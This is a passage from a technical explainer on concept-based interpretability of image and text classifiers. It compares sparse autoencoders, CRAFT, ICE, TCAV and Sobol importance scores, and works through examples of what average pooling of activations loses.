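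Once trained, a sparse autoencoder computes coefficients much faster than CRAFT, which solves a least squares problem for each new image. But the autoencoder's encoder is only a weighted sum followed by a simple function, so it may not find the best coefficients for a given dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that one step of an NMF solver resembles one layer of a network with ReLU, so running the solver to the end is like using an encoder with many layers.

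Sparse autoencoders have become popular mainly because they scale. Engineers can train them on small batches of data with the same software used for any neural network. Standard solvers for K-means, PCA and NMF usually do not work this way. NMF also cannot handle the negative activations that many layers in modern transformers produce. Fel and colleagues therefore analysed DINOv2, a vision transformer, with two relatives of NMF that allow negative activations. With 2,000 concepts each, these explained 55% and 67% of the variance, compared with 84% to 90% for standard sparse autoencoders.

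### A dictionary for one class or for everything

CRAFT builds a separate dictionary of 25 concepts for each class, whereas a sparse autoencoder builds one dictionary for every kind of input, typically with many times more concepts than the layer has dimensions. Combining CRAFT's dictionaries for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would reduce this difference, giving 25,000 concept directions in the 2,048-dimensional space of ResNet50's last convolutional layer.

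The combined collection would still differ from a single large dictionary because CRAFT fits each class separately. "Grass" may appear as slightly different directions under "cow", "golf ball" and "lawn mower", and nothing in the method links them. A shared dictionary can use one direction for grass wherever it occurs, so researchers can test which classes depend on it. It also works for networks that have no classes. However, a person can look through 25 concepts in a few minutes, but would need a way to choose which of 25,000 to look at.

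Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) built one of the largest concept dictionaries for a vision model, with 32,000 concepts, and made it available to browse on a public website. The model, DINOv2, learned from unlabelled images, so it has no labels for CRAFT to start from. It turns each image into 261 vectors, called tokens. Of these, 256 stand for small patches of the image, one is a class token and four are "registers", which belong to no patch. Each token has 768 dimensions, so the dictionary has about 42 concepts per dimension. Fel and colleagues trained it with 50 passes over about 365 million tokens from 1.4 million images. To make the result more stable, they required each concept's direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

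Only eight of the 32,000 concepts are active for each token, yet they explain more than 88% of the variance. The fit is much closer than in the 2023 comparison, although the two results come from different networks and only the earlier one used pooled activations.

For classes such as "rabbit", "fox" and "cat", one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It disappeared when Fel and colleagues masked the animal, so it depends on the animal being somewhere else in the image. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Someone who saw only a map of where such a concept is active would probably mistake it for "background" and conclude that the classification relies on scenery. Hundreds of other concepts are active only on the register tokens and respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur, so a method that looks only at image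 patches would miss them.

Some concepts in the dictionary also do not fit the assumptions behind it. Three are active throughout the dataset and encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Some pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in almost opposite directions. Because coefficients cannot be negative, the autoencoder needs two concepts for what may be one scale from white to black. The number of concepts in a dictionary is therefore an unreliable measure of how many things a network represents.

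### Which concepts an autoencoder can find

The choice of σ limits which concepts an autoencoder can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Projecting Assumptions* by working out, for each design, the region of activation space where a single concept can be active. For a concept to stand for only one thing, that region has to match the region where the thing occurs.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a concept is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a fixed value, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Both designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from all the others. In a TopK autoencoder, a concept is active when its value is among the k largest, so its region depends on the competing concepts. If the constants in b are zero, doubling an activation vector doubles every value and leaves their order unchanged. The regions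 are then pyramids that spread out from the origin, and which concepts are active depends only on the vector's direction.

TopK also uses the same number of concepts for every input. This suits data whose concepts are all equally complex, but some concepts may vary along one dimension and others along many.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data in which clusters of points stood in for concepts. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no flat cut could isolate them from the larger clusters around them. They scored how well a single autoencoder concept matched each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a cluster that a flat cut could isolate, but never above 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's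 variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions along which the cluster varied. The other designs could use more concepts for clusters that varied along more dimensions.

They then designed SpaDE, an autoencoder without these two limitations. It compares an activation vector with learned reference points and activates concepts according to the distances. The coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, but the number of non-zero ones can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, its best concepts also matched the classes most closely, with perfect scores for some, such as "French horn" and "gas pump".

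These tests favour SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the same two properties they built into the artificial data. The DINOv2 dictionary had only 200 concepts, fewer than the layer's 768 dimensions. The scores measured agreement with human labels, which need not be the categories the network uses. Hindupur and colleagues do not present SpaDE as the best for every purpose. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and it may split one concept into several overly specific ones. The failures of the older designs are stronger evidence than SpaDE's success, since they follow from the shape of the regions. A concept missing from a dictionary may still be in the network, in a form that this type of autoencoder cannot isolate.

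### Concepts that need more than one direction

All the methods so far describe a concept with a single direction and a single coefficient. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A single direction can't capture this circle because a straight line never returns to its starting point. In 2023, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff proposed treating a whole subspace, such as a plane, as one concept. The coefficient then becomes a list of numbers that gives a position in the subspace.

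*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier unification to include such concepts. It describes extraction as an encoder and a decoder, where the encoder may return several numbers for each concept. A separate function turns these into one number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present. For days of the week, the encoder could return a position on the circle, and the separate function could indicate whether the text mentions a day.

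Ordinary sparse autoencoders can also rebuild a circle, but they have to divide it among several directions. If the circle is centred on the origin, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reach every point on it with non-negative coefficients, but each would be active for four or five of the seven days and would be hard to name. The autoencoder could instead use one direction per day, which would be easy to name, but the list of directions wouldn't show that the days form a circle.

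*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied which of these happens. A manifold is roughly a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle. The study found many manifolds in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for age, temperature and colour. Moving an activation along a curve, for instance from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses at least some of these shapes.

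Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, with a dictionary of 512 concepts. When about four concepts could be active at a time, a small group of concepts covered each shape well. With fewer, the autoencoder split the shapes among unrelated groups of concepts. With more, many redundant concepts became active for the same point, and each responded to a wide range of values. They call this dilution. They found that autoencoders often learn a mixture of broad and local concepts, so the shape is rarely visible in any single concept.

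Someone who interprets such concepts one at a time may find no meaning in them, or the wrong one, so Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of concepts instead. They fit a statistical model from physics that estimates whether each pair of concepts tends to be active together or to exclude each other. On the artificial data, this recovered the original shapes without labels. They consider the method a stopgap because concepts that respond to a mixture of things make the groups unreliable.

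In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues go further and suggest that the concepts in DINOv2 may be regions instead of directions. A token might be a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures, where each of these is a position between a few extreme examples. They base the idea partly on how transformers work. Each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, computes a weighted average of vectors. An average lies between the vectors being averaged, so each head's output stays within a bounded region. The network then adds the heads' outputs together. The idea is still a hypothesis. If it is correct, increasing a coefficient makes a token more rabbit-like only up to a point, after which the activation leaves the region that the network uses for animals.

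## What is lost when activations are averaged before concepts are extracted?

The extracted concepts depend on what each row of A describes, as well as on the constraints a method places on U and W. CRAFT averages a convolutional layer's grid of activation vectors into one row per crop, whereas the DINOv2 dictionary has a row for every token. An extraction method cannot recover information lost in the averaging, whatever constraints it uses.

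If the grid has m positions and aₛ is the activation vector at position s, average pooling computes

ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m.

At the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, this leaves one number for every 49.

Many classifiers themselves average the final grid of activations. Older designs instead turned this grid into one long vector and passed it through several fully connected layers, which tended to overfit. According to *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017), averaging has the advantages that it has no parameters to fit and that its output changes less when an object shifts. Both help a network label photographs, but an explanation may need the information that averaging removes.

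### Images with the same average

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, where channel 1 responds to wheels and channel 2 to grass. In a photograph of a parked bicycle, wheels fill two positions and grass fills the other two, so the activations are (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 4), and their average is (2, 2). In a photograph of an abandoned bicycle, grass has grown through the wheels, and the activations are (2, 2) at all four positions. Their average is also (2, 2), so a method that receives only averages has to give both photographs the same coefficients.

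Averaging also loses where objects are and how many there are. Moving the wheels from the left of the picture to the right doesn't change the average. One wheel that produces 8 at a single position gives the same average as two wheels that produce 4 each, so a pooled coefficient could mean one clear wheel or two faint ones.

Averaging can also merge two concepts. Suppose a dictionary W rebuilds the activations at every position exactly, so that aₛ = uₛWᵀ. Then

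ā = ūWᵀ,

where ū is the average of the coefficients. Any dictionary that fits the positions therefore fits the averages, but the reverse is not true. In the earlier three-channel example, wheel was (2, 1, 0) and grass was (0, 1, 3). If every crop has three positions of grass for each position of wheel, at equal strength, every average is a multiple of

(2, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 4, 9).

This one direction rebuilds every row of A, and nothing in A shows that the direction combines wheel and grass. The individual positions would still contain pure wheel and pure grass. Real photographs rarely keep such exact proportions, but some come close. For example, eyes and noses take up similar shares of most faces, so a solver has only small differences to separate them by.

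Averaging activations across positions weakens the signal from small objects most. Suppose a bird produces an activation of 10 in one channel at one of 49 positions, while the sky produces 1 in another channel at all of them. Before averaging, the bird accounts for 100 of the 149 units of squared length, or 67%. After averaging, the bird's channel has a value of 0.2 and the sky's has 1, so the bird's share falls to 4%. Because factorisation minimises squared error, leaving the bird out now adds little to the error. In general, if an object covers a fraction q of the positions at constant strength, its contribution to the squared length is proportional to q when each position has its own row, but to q² after averaging.

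In these examples, a channel responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern occurs. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that a network can instead use different channels for different locations, so that position survives averaging. They placed small pictures on a black grid and trained a network to report the location, with average pooling as its final step. The network was 100% accurate on grids of up to 7 × 7 locations. When they randomly shuffled the pooled channels before a final linear layer, accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid fell to about 21%, so the network encoded location mostly by which channel had a high value.

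Islam and colleagues report that they could recover position from the pooled channels of networks trained for ordinary tasks such as classification, not only from those of a network that had to learn location. Position also affected predictions. When they shifted test images by up to eight pixels, a standard network trained on CIFAR-100 gave the same label only 70% of the time. Training it to produce similar pooled vectors for different crops of an image raised this to 86%. Pooling therefore removes the spatial grid, but the resulting vector can still contain information about position.

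### When the classifier averages too

Pooling can also be used deliberately to remove position. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) look for concepts by clustering images that produce similar activations. They treat position as a confounding factor because an animal's place in the picture doesn't change what it is. If their method compared activation grids position by position, two photographs of the same dog could fall into different clusters because the dog had moved.

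A stronger defence of pooling applies to the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet50, where the head itself consists of average pooling followed by a linear layer. If v is the list of weights for one label and b is a constant, the score is

h = ā · v + b,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The parked and abandoned bicycles have the same ā, so they get the same score for every label. Averaging before extraction discards nothing that could have changed the output at this point, because the head discards it as well.

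The linear head also makes a concept's effect easy to calculate. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They show that one unit of a concept with direction w adds w · v to the score, whatever the image. The score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, the constant b and the contribution from the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

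But an explanation can reproduce the score and still mislead. Suppose the head's score is three times channel 1. A unit of wheel, (2, 1, 0), adds 6 to the score, and a unit of grass, (0, 1, 3), adds nothing. The merged direction, (2, 4, 9), also adds 6. Three-quarters of the area in its example crops is grass, so a person might well name it "grass" and conclude that the classifier relies on grass. The average contains everything the head uses, but a method may not be able to recover the right concepts from a collection of averages.

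### Earlier layers need the whole grid

At earlier layers, the head still contains convolutions and nonlinear steps that operate on the grid. Suppose the next layer subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 at each position and replaces negative results with zero. The parked bicycle gives 4, 4, 0 and 0, with an average of 2. The abandoned bicycle gives 0 everywhere. The two photographs had the same average before this step but not after it, so no calculation that starts from ā can reproduce the output for both. A real convolution also combines neighbouring positions, so the arrangement of values on the grid matters too.

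This affects CRAFT because it goes back to earlier layers to split unclear concepts. To estimate importance, Fel and colleagues run the head on activations rebuilt from randomly scaled coefficients, and they write the output as

h((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ),

where M contains random numbers between 0 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If U has one row per crop, the product also has one row per crop. A linear head that follows pooling can use that row directly, but a head that starts at an earlier layer needs a vector for every position.

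Copying the rebuilt vector to every position would give the head a complete grid, but with the wrong activations. The parked bicycle's activations would become (2, 2) everywhere, and the next layer's output would fall from 2 to 0 even with no concept changed. It is better to keep W fixed, calculate coefficients separately at each position, and scale a concept by the same random number across the grid.

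Even then, a dictionary fitted to averages may rebuild individual positions badly. Suppose every photograph in the set has an average proportional to (1, 1), and the dictionary contains only that direction. It rebuilds all the averages perfectly, but at a position with activations (4, 0), its closest approximation is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2), and the next layer's output is again 0 instead of 2. Anyone who scores concepts at an earlier layer should therefore first run the head on the rebuilt grid with no concepts changed. If the output is already far from the original, the importance scores describe a different calculation from the one the network performed.

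Zhang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using the last layer. Their method, ICE, can be applied at earlier layers, but a concept's effect there differs between positions and images, so ICE can only estimate an average effect. It shifts the activations slightly in both directions along the concept, measures the change in the score, and averages over all positions and images. If a concept raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, these effects can cancel out in the average.

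### Crops as a partial remedy

CRAFT reduces this loss by averaging over crops rather than whole photographs. If a 224-pixel image is divided into a 7 × 7 grid, each position is about 32 pixels wide. A bird that fills one position would fill a quarter of a 64-pixel crop. If the network responded equally strongly to the enlarged bird, the pooled value would rise from 0.2 to 2.5. Crops also help separate concepts that would otherwise merge, since one crop may contain mostly wheel and the next mostly grass.

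However, enlarged crops differ from the images the network normally classifies. Enlarging a 64-pixel crop to 224 pixels magnifies it 3.5 times. Fine fur becomes thick, blurred strands, and channels that respond to fur at its usual size may not respond to these strands. Even a network trained on cropped images may produce different activations for a wheel in a crop than for the same wheel in a whole photograph.

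Cropping also removes the surroundings, even though the activations at one position in a late layer can depend on much of the image. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts are an extreme case, because they depend on an animal in another part of the image. A crop containing only the background would not activate them, so a dictionary fitted to such crops could miss them.

Cropping helps to find the directions, but it does not prevent dilution when CRAFT describes a complete photograph. CRAFT then pools the activations of the whole image before solving for the coefficients, so the distant bird's coefficient is again 0.2. A concept attribution map can show which pixels produced this coefficient, but users cannot tell from it that the coefficient is small only because the bird is small.

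### One row for each position

ICE does not average before the factorisation. Zhang and colleagues give each position in the grids of n images its own row, so A has n × m rows and one column per channel. With 500 photographs and a 7 × 7 grid, A has 24,500 rows. ICE then applies ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation. A concept's coefficients at the 49 positions of an image form a small map, which ICE enlarges to show where the concept is, without tracing anything back to the pixels.

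At the last layer, pooling can be done after the factorisation. As Kůr and colleagues describe it, ICE averages each concept's coefficient map and multiplies the result by the concept's weight for the label. The parked bicycle would have separate maps for wheel and grass, and their averages would still give the right score.

The way ICE builds its matrix does not support Fel and colleagues' objection that it finds localised concepts, with "grass" at the bottom of an image being a different concept from "grass" at the top. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so grass should produce similar channel values, say (1, 3), at both places. Both become rows of A, which contain no information about position, and ICE rebuilds them from the same dictionary. Grass therefore doesn't need a separate direction for each place.

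The objection would apply to a method that joined the activations at all positions of an image into one long vector. With two positions and two channels, grass at the top would give (1, 3, 0, 0) and grass at the bottom (0, 0, 1, 3). These vectors are perpendicular, so one direction could not represent both. ICE could separate grass at the top from grass at the bottom if the network used different channels for different places, as the network of Islam and colleagues did. But average pooling would preserve that difference, so CRAFT could separate them too.

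Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, also reject pooling before factorisation. They argue that pooling assumes a concept is spread evenly across the image and averages out small parts such as pointed ears. Their method, LAD, gives each position its own row and uses a language model and an image-text model to fix what each concept means before it learns the directions. They add that separate rows increase the effective sample size from the number of images to the number of positions. That overstates the gain, because neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the same photograph and share its lighting and objects, so a thousand positions from 20 photographs vary much less than a thousand photographs.

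They also point out that a dictionary that reconstructs every position well also reconstructs the average ā, which is what a linear head receives. The error in ā is the average of the errors at the positions, so its squared length is at most the average of their squared lengths.

Methods that keep positions suit industrial inspection, because a defect may occupy very little of the image. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, applied one such method, ECLAD, to networks that inspect textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar modules. ECLAD enlarges the activation grids from several layers to the size of the image and joins them, so that every pixel has its own vector. It then clusters the pixels, and each cluster marks out a region in every image. Posada-Moreno and colleagues report that these regions matched the visual cues that human experts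 would use. The vectors take up so much memory that ECLAD must process the images in batches. They also contain less detail than their number suggests, because enlarging a 7 × 7 grid only interpolates between its 49 positions.

### What the experiments compare

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of pooling on matrix factorisation. Existing comparisons also change other things. In tests by Akash and colleagues on ResNet34, CRAFT scored 0.81 on concept deletion, where higher was better, against 0.55 for ICE and 0.51 for plain factorisation by position. This suggests that keeping positions is not enough to find the concepts a network uses. But CRAFT both pools activations and fits its dictionary to enlarged crops, so the gap may come from either or both. A direct test would use the same crops, layer and number of concepts, factorise the activations with and without pooling,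 and run the same deletion test on both dictionaries.

The closest thing to such a test is a clustering comparison by Bäuerle and colleagues. They kept the rest of their method fixed and described each channel in five ways: the full grid, its highest value, its lowest and highest values, its average, and its average with its standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary across the grid. The two descriptions that included the average produced the most clusters, and the full grid produced the fewest. However, more clusters are not necessarily better, and they did not test whether the network used any of them. The full grid also has many more dimensions, which can make clustering harder for reasons unrelated to position. Clustering on the full grid compares images position by position, so it is closer to joining the positions into one long row than to ICE.

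A more informative comparison clustered ImageNet photographs by their activations at an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV3. Some of these photographs show an object on an artificial white background. Using each channel's highest value grouped them with photographs that merely contained something white. Using the average split them into three slightly different clusters. Adding the standard deviation put most of them in one cluster and separated them best from other pictures with white areas.

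Both bicycles have an average of (2, 2), but their standard deviations differ: (2, 2) for the parked bicycle and (0, 0) for the abandoned one. The standard deviation does not distinguish every case, however. If an overgrown bicycle fills half of a picture and bare tarmac the other half, the activations might be (4, 4), (4, 4), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The average and standard deviation then match those of the parked bicycle, although wheels and grass now occur in the same places. The head also does not take a standard deviation as input, so a dictionary that included it could not be tested by rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network.

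### Directions that include a location

TCAV puts the activations from every position into one long vector, then learns a direction from a user's example pictures. The direction has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes".

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) developed a way to detect whether a concept direction depends on position. They rearrange the direction into the shape of the activation grid and calculate the length of the part at each position, which they call a spatial norm. Together, these norms map where the direction is sensitive. For pictures with striped or red objects in random places, the map was even, at least when averaged over several directions learned from different samples. When the objects appeared only on the left, the norms on the right were close to zero.

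They also trained a network on artificial pictures in which one class was "striped triangles on the left". TCAV gave high scores to the directions for stripes on the left and triangles on the left. For the same patterns on the right, the scores often did not differ significantly from those of random directions. The class depended on location, so a direction that includes location was the right description. A single pooled coefficient for "stripes" would not have shown this dependence unless the network's channels also encoded position.

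In other cases the location comes from the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin and learned a direction for "dark borders", the black bands at the edges of some images. At early layers, the direction was sensitive mainly to the top edge, which its name does not indicate. When they randomly flipped the example pictures horizontally and vertically, the direction became better at recognising dark borders, but its sensitivity remained uneven across the image. They took this as a sign that the network itself represents the borders asymmetrically.

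### Class tokens, patches and sentences

In a vision transformer, the right vector to analyse depends on which tokens the head uses. A common design classifies an image from the class token alone, so averaging the patch tokens at the last layer would describe vectors that the head never receives. Huang and Chang's counting network is one example, since exchanging its object patches in the last layers left the answer unchanged. The argument that pooling is safe for ResNet50 does not apply to such a network.

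Averaging all the tokens does not help much either. DINOv2 has 261 tokens per image, so the class token would make up less than 0.4% of the average and the four registers about 1.5%. At earlier layers, attention still has to move information between individual tokens, so the later layers need each token separately.

Pooling does remove some distractions from a transformer. Every image contains the same grid of patches, so DINOv2's concepts for the left, right and bottom of the image contribute nearly the same amount to every average and cannot distinguish one image from another. This does not rule out other effects of location. Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that concept directions in transformers can also depend on location, although spatial norms cannot show this dependence in transformers.

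Text raises the same problem, with sentences in place of crops. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapts CRAFT to text classifiers. It collects texts to which the model gives the same label, cuts them into excerpts and factorises the activations, using one vector per excerpt. The model is RoBERTa, a transformer for text, with a ReLU added inside its classification head to prevent negative activations. By that stage the model has already reduced each excerpt to a single vector, so the longer the excerpt, the more text its vector summarises.

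Jourdan and colleagues considered three kinds of excerpt: whole texts, sentences of at least six words, and clauses. They write that the choice "heavily impacts" the explanations. A whole review works for finding its general mood, but if it praises a beer's aroma and complains about its taste, both opinions end up in the same vector. Splitting the review into sentences separates them. They rejected excerpts of one or two words as usually too vague. Short excerpts also lose context, as crops do. For example, "It never arrives" is hard to classify without the preceding sentence, which promised a plot. They chose the length by trial and error and acknowledge that it may not suit every case.

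To find where in an excerpt a concept occurs, COCKATIEL removes one word or clause at a time, runs the model again and records how much the concept's coefficient falls. This recovers some of the information about location that the single vector lacks, but only for one concept at a time. If two phrases express the same idea, removing only one may hardly change the coefficient.

Jourdan and colleagues tested the concepts on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The model had been trained only to predict whether the overall rating was positive. For each aspect, they searched for the concept that best matched the marked passages. With 20 concepts, the F1 score, which combines the share of marked passages found with the share of selected text that was correct, averaged 47 out of 100 and ranged from 69 for appearance to 32 for palate.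 ConRAT, a model trained to produce such concepts, averaged 41. Using the human labels to choose the best match favours the method, and as they point out, the test does not measure whether a concept affects the model's predictions. In a separate test on film reviews, removing concepts in order of estimated importance reduced the model's score faster than removing them at random.

Other methods average the vectors of all the tokens in a text. In a 200-token review, a single "not" then has a weight of 0.5% in the average. With fixed word vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have identical averages. Transformers lose less because each token's vector contains information about the words around it, but the average still mixes information from different parts of the text. Sparse autoencoders for language models usually avoid this by taking one token's activations at a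 time.

### Rare patterns

A similar loss occurs when a method combines many images, even if it keeps every position. A pattern that appears in many rows contributes more to the total error, so it influences the dictionary more. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "important and frequently-appearing directions", but a direction can appear frequently without being important to the classifier.

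Suppose 900 of 1,000 crops labelled "shovel" contain a handle with a coefficient of 1, and ten contain an unusual pattern with a coefficient of 3. If the two directions have length 1 and do not overlap, the handle accounts for 900 units of squared length and the unusual pattern for 90. A solver with room for one more direction could add the unusual pattern and remove 90 units of error, but a second direction for a slightly different handle would be better if it removed more than 90 units, a tenth of the handle's total. The dictionary might then contain two kinds of handle and omit the pattern that decided the ten unusual cases.

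This matters most for explaining mistakes, which are often rare. CRAFT includes misclassified photographs in its set, but they make up a small part of it when the classifier is accurate. The photograph of the astronaut labelled "shovel" would have had little influence on the dictionary even if it had been in the set. Building a separate dictionary for each label helps with patterns that are rare across ImageNet but common within one class. It does not help with patterns that are rare within the class.

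Clustering has a similar bias. Bäuerle and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to five images, so a pattern found in only four could not form a cluster. Larger samples generally produced more and finer clusters, and a cluster of night scenes appeared in the training images but not in the test images. In ResNet50 V2, they found clusters of people holding fish, and some of the clusters for fish labels contained no fish under water. Nearly all the training photographs of tench, one of these fish, show someone holding it. The clusters reveal a possible shortcut in the network, but they cannot show how it responds to a tench in a river, because the sample contained too few such photographs to form a cluster.

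A user who wants to explain an unusual mistake can add similar photographs to the set. This gives the relevant pattern more weight in the factorisation, but it also makes the size and order of the dictionary's concepts depend partly on which photographs the user chose.

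## How is a concept's importance to a prediction measured?

A dictionary fitted to activations alone does not show which of its concepts affect the output. In the earlier example of a bicycle on a lawn, the activations contained three units of grass, yet removing them left the head's score at 10. Researchers measure a concept's importance by working out how the output responds when the concept changes. Their methods differ mainly in how large a change to the concept they consider and what happens to the other concepts meanwhile.

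### Small changes: the TCAV score

TCAV considers a very small change. For a concept with direction w, scaled to length 1, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of a label's score as the directional derivative

S(x) = the limit of [h(g(x) + εw) − h(g(x))] / ε as ε shrinks to zero.

The derivative of the score along a concept's direction w equals ∇h(g(x)) · w, where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If the head computes three times the first neuron minus the second, the gradient is (3, −1). Wheel, at (2, 1), then has a derivative of 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 before scaling, and grass, at (1, 3), has a derivative of 3 × 1 − 3 = 0.

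The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of the derivative counts, so a concept that raises the class score of every image by a tiny amount gets a TCAV score of 1. A value of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues relearn a concept's direction many times and use a t-test to check whether its TCAV scores differ from 0.5.

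This score cannot rank concepts at the last layer, where the head is linear. The gradient there is the same for every image, so every concept scores either 0 or 1.

At earlier layers the gradient varies between images, perhaps too much. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues object that gradients are noisy, and that the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. Suppose the output depends on a concept's coefficient u as u + 0.1 sin(100u). Raising u from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.95, so the concept clearly matters. But the curve has ripples that make its slope negative for nearly half of the values in this range. If the images' coefficients were spread evenly over the range, the TCAV score would be about 0.53, barely different from that of a concept with no effect.

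A derivative can also be zero for an important concept. If a photograph already shows enough of a wheel to saturate the head's output, showing slightly more doesn't change that output, although removing the wheel entirely might change the label.

### Large changes: the total Sobol index

CRAFT makes larger changes, using a measure from sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs to a calculation drive its result. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1 and runs the head on the rebuilt activations to get an output Y. After many repetitions, the total Sobol index of concept i is

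Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the random numbers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance of the output when only Mᵢ varies and the other concepts' numbers stay fixed, averaged over many settings of those other numbers. The denominator is the variance of the output when all the numbers vary.

Suppose Y = 3M₁ + M₂. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, so 3M₁ has a variance of 9/12, M₂ has 1/12, and Y has 10/12. The indices are therefore 0.9 and 0.1. The first concept contributes three times as much to the output as the second, but its index is nine times as high because variance scales with the square of the coefficient.

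Suppose Y = M₁M₂, so that each concept matters only when the other is present. The average of Y is 1/4 and the average of Y² is 1/9, so the variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. With M₂ fixed, the variance from M₁ is M₂²/12, which averages to 1/36, or 4/144, over M₂. Each concept therefore has an index of 4/7, and the two add up to 8/7.

Total indices can add up to more than 1 because they count interactions more than once. The Hoeffding decomposition splits the output's variance into parts due to each concept alone, each pair, each group of three, and so on. In the product example, each concept alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance and their interaction for 1/7, and both total indices include that 1/7. With 25 concepts, there are more than 33 million parts. A concept's total index adds up all the parts that involve it, so nobody has to estimate them one by one.

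Fel and colleagues estimate it by comparing pairs of runs that differ only in one concept's random number. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs gives the numerator. In a later comparison, they used 32 starting sets of random numbers. With 25 concepts, that takes at least 32 × 26 = 832 runs of the head, which are fast because the encoder doesn't have to run again. They choose the numbers to cover the range more evenly than random ones would. But each numerator is calculated from only 32 squared differences, so small gaps between concepts in the ranking may be due to chance.

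### What a Sobol index leaves out

Because the indices are based on variance, they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. Y = 3M₁ − M₂ gives the same indices as Y = 3M₁ + M₂, although M₂ lowers the score in the first. In the astronaut example, a high index for "ski pants" shows that the concept affects the "shovel" score, but not that it raises it. Removing the concept and checking whether the score rises or falls would show the direction of the effect.

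The index is also a share of the total variance, so it does not measure how much the output changes. For example, Y = 0.03M₁ + 0.01M₂ again gives indices of 0.9 and 0.1, even if such small changes could never affect the label. Because the random numbers only scale coefficients down, a concept absent from an image gets an index of zero. If a network labels a picture "wolf" partly because the picture contains no collar, the index for "collar" is still zero.

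Another difficulty is that CRAFT draws each concept's number independently, while concepts often occur together in real images. Dogs' eyes and noses, for example, appear in fairly steady proportions. When two independent numbers scale them, half the time one number is more than twice the other, so the head often receives activations for a face with strong eyes and a faint nose. The network may never have processed such activations before, and the index partly reflects how it handles them. This makes no difference for a linear head, which treats each concept separately, but it can matter at earlier layers.

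Finally, the head receives activations rebuilt from the dictionary. Anything the dictionary failed to capture is missing from every run, so it cannot affect any index. Kůr and colleagues treat the encoder, dictionary and head together as a separate model whose predictions may differ from the original's, and prove bounds on the difference. If the original score is 10 and the rebuilt activations give 7, the indices measure how the concepts affect the score of 7.

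### Importance as attribution in concept space

Fel and colleagues point out, in the paper that unified the extraction methods, that heatmap methods can also score concepts. If the coefficients u replace the pixels and h(uWᵀ) replaces the network, any heatmap method produces one score per concept. TCAV's derivative and CRAFT's Sobol index are two examples, and Fel and colleagues derived seven more, including occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE.

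These rules can give different results. For example, if the head multiplies two coefficients that both equal 1, the output is 1. One rule in the table, from Kůr and colleagues, measures the effect of adding a concept on its own.

| Rule | Score of a concept | Value for each concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept alone | Output with only this concept, minus output with none | 0 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the output when this concept is removed | 1 |
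| Gradient times input | Coefficient times the derivative of the output | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Coefficient times the average derivative while all coefficients grow from zero to their actual values | ½ |
| RISE | Average output with this concept at full strength and the others randomly scaled | ½ |

None of these values is wrong. Neither concept produces any output alone, so removing either one eliminates all of it. Only the integrated gradients scores are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no concepts. Readers of a list of important concepts therefore need to know which rule produced it.

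With a linear head the disagreement nearly disappears. If v is again the list of weights for a label, a concept with coefficient u and direction w contributes

c = u(w · v)

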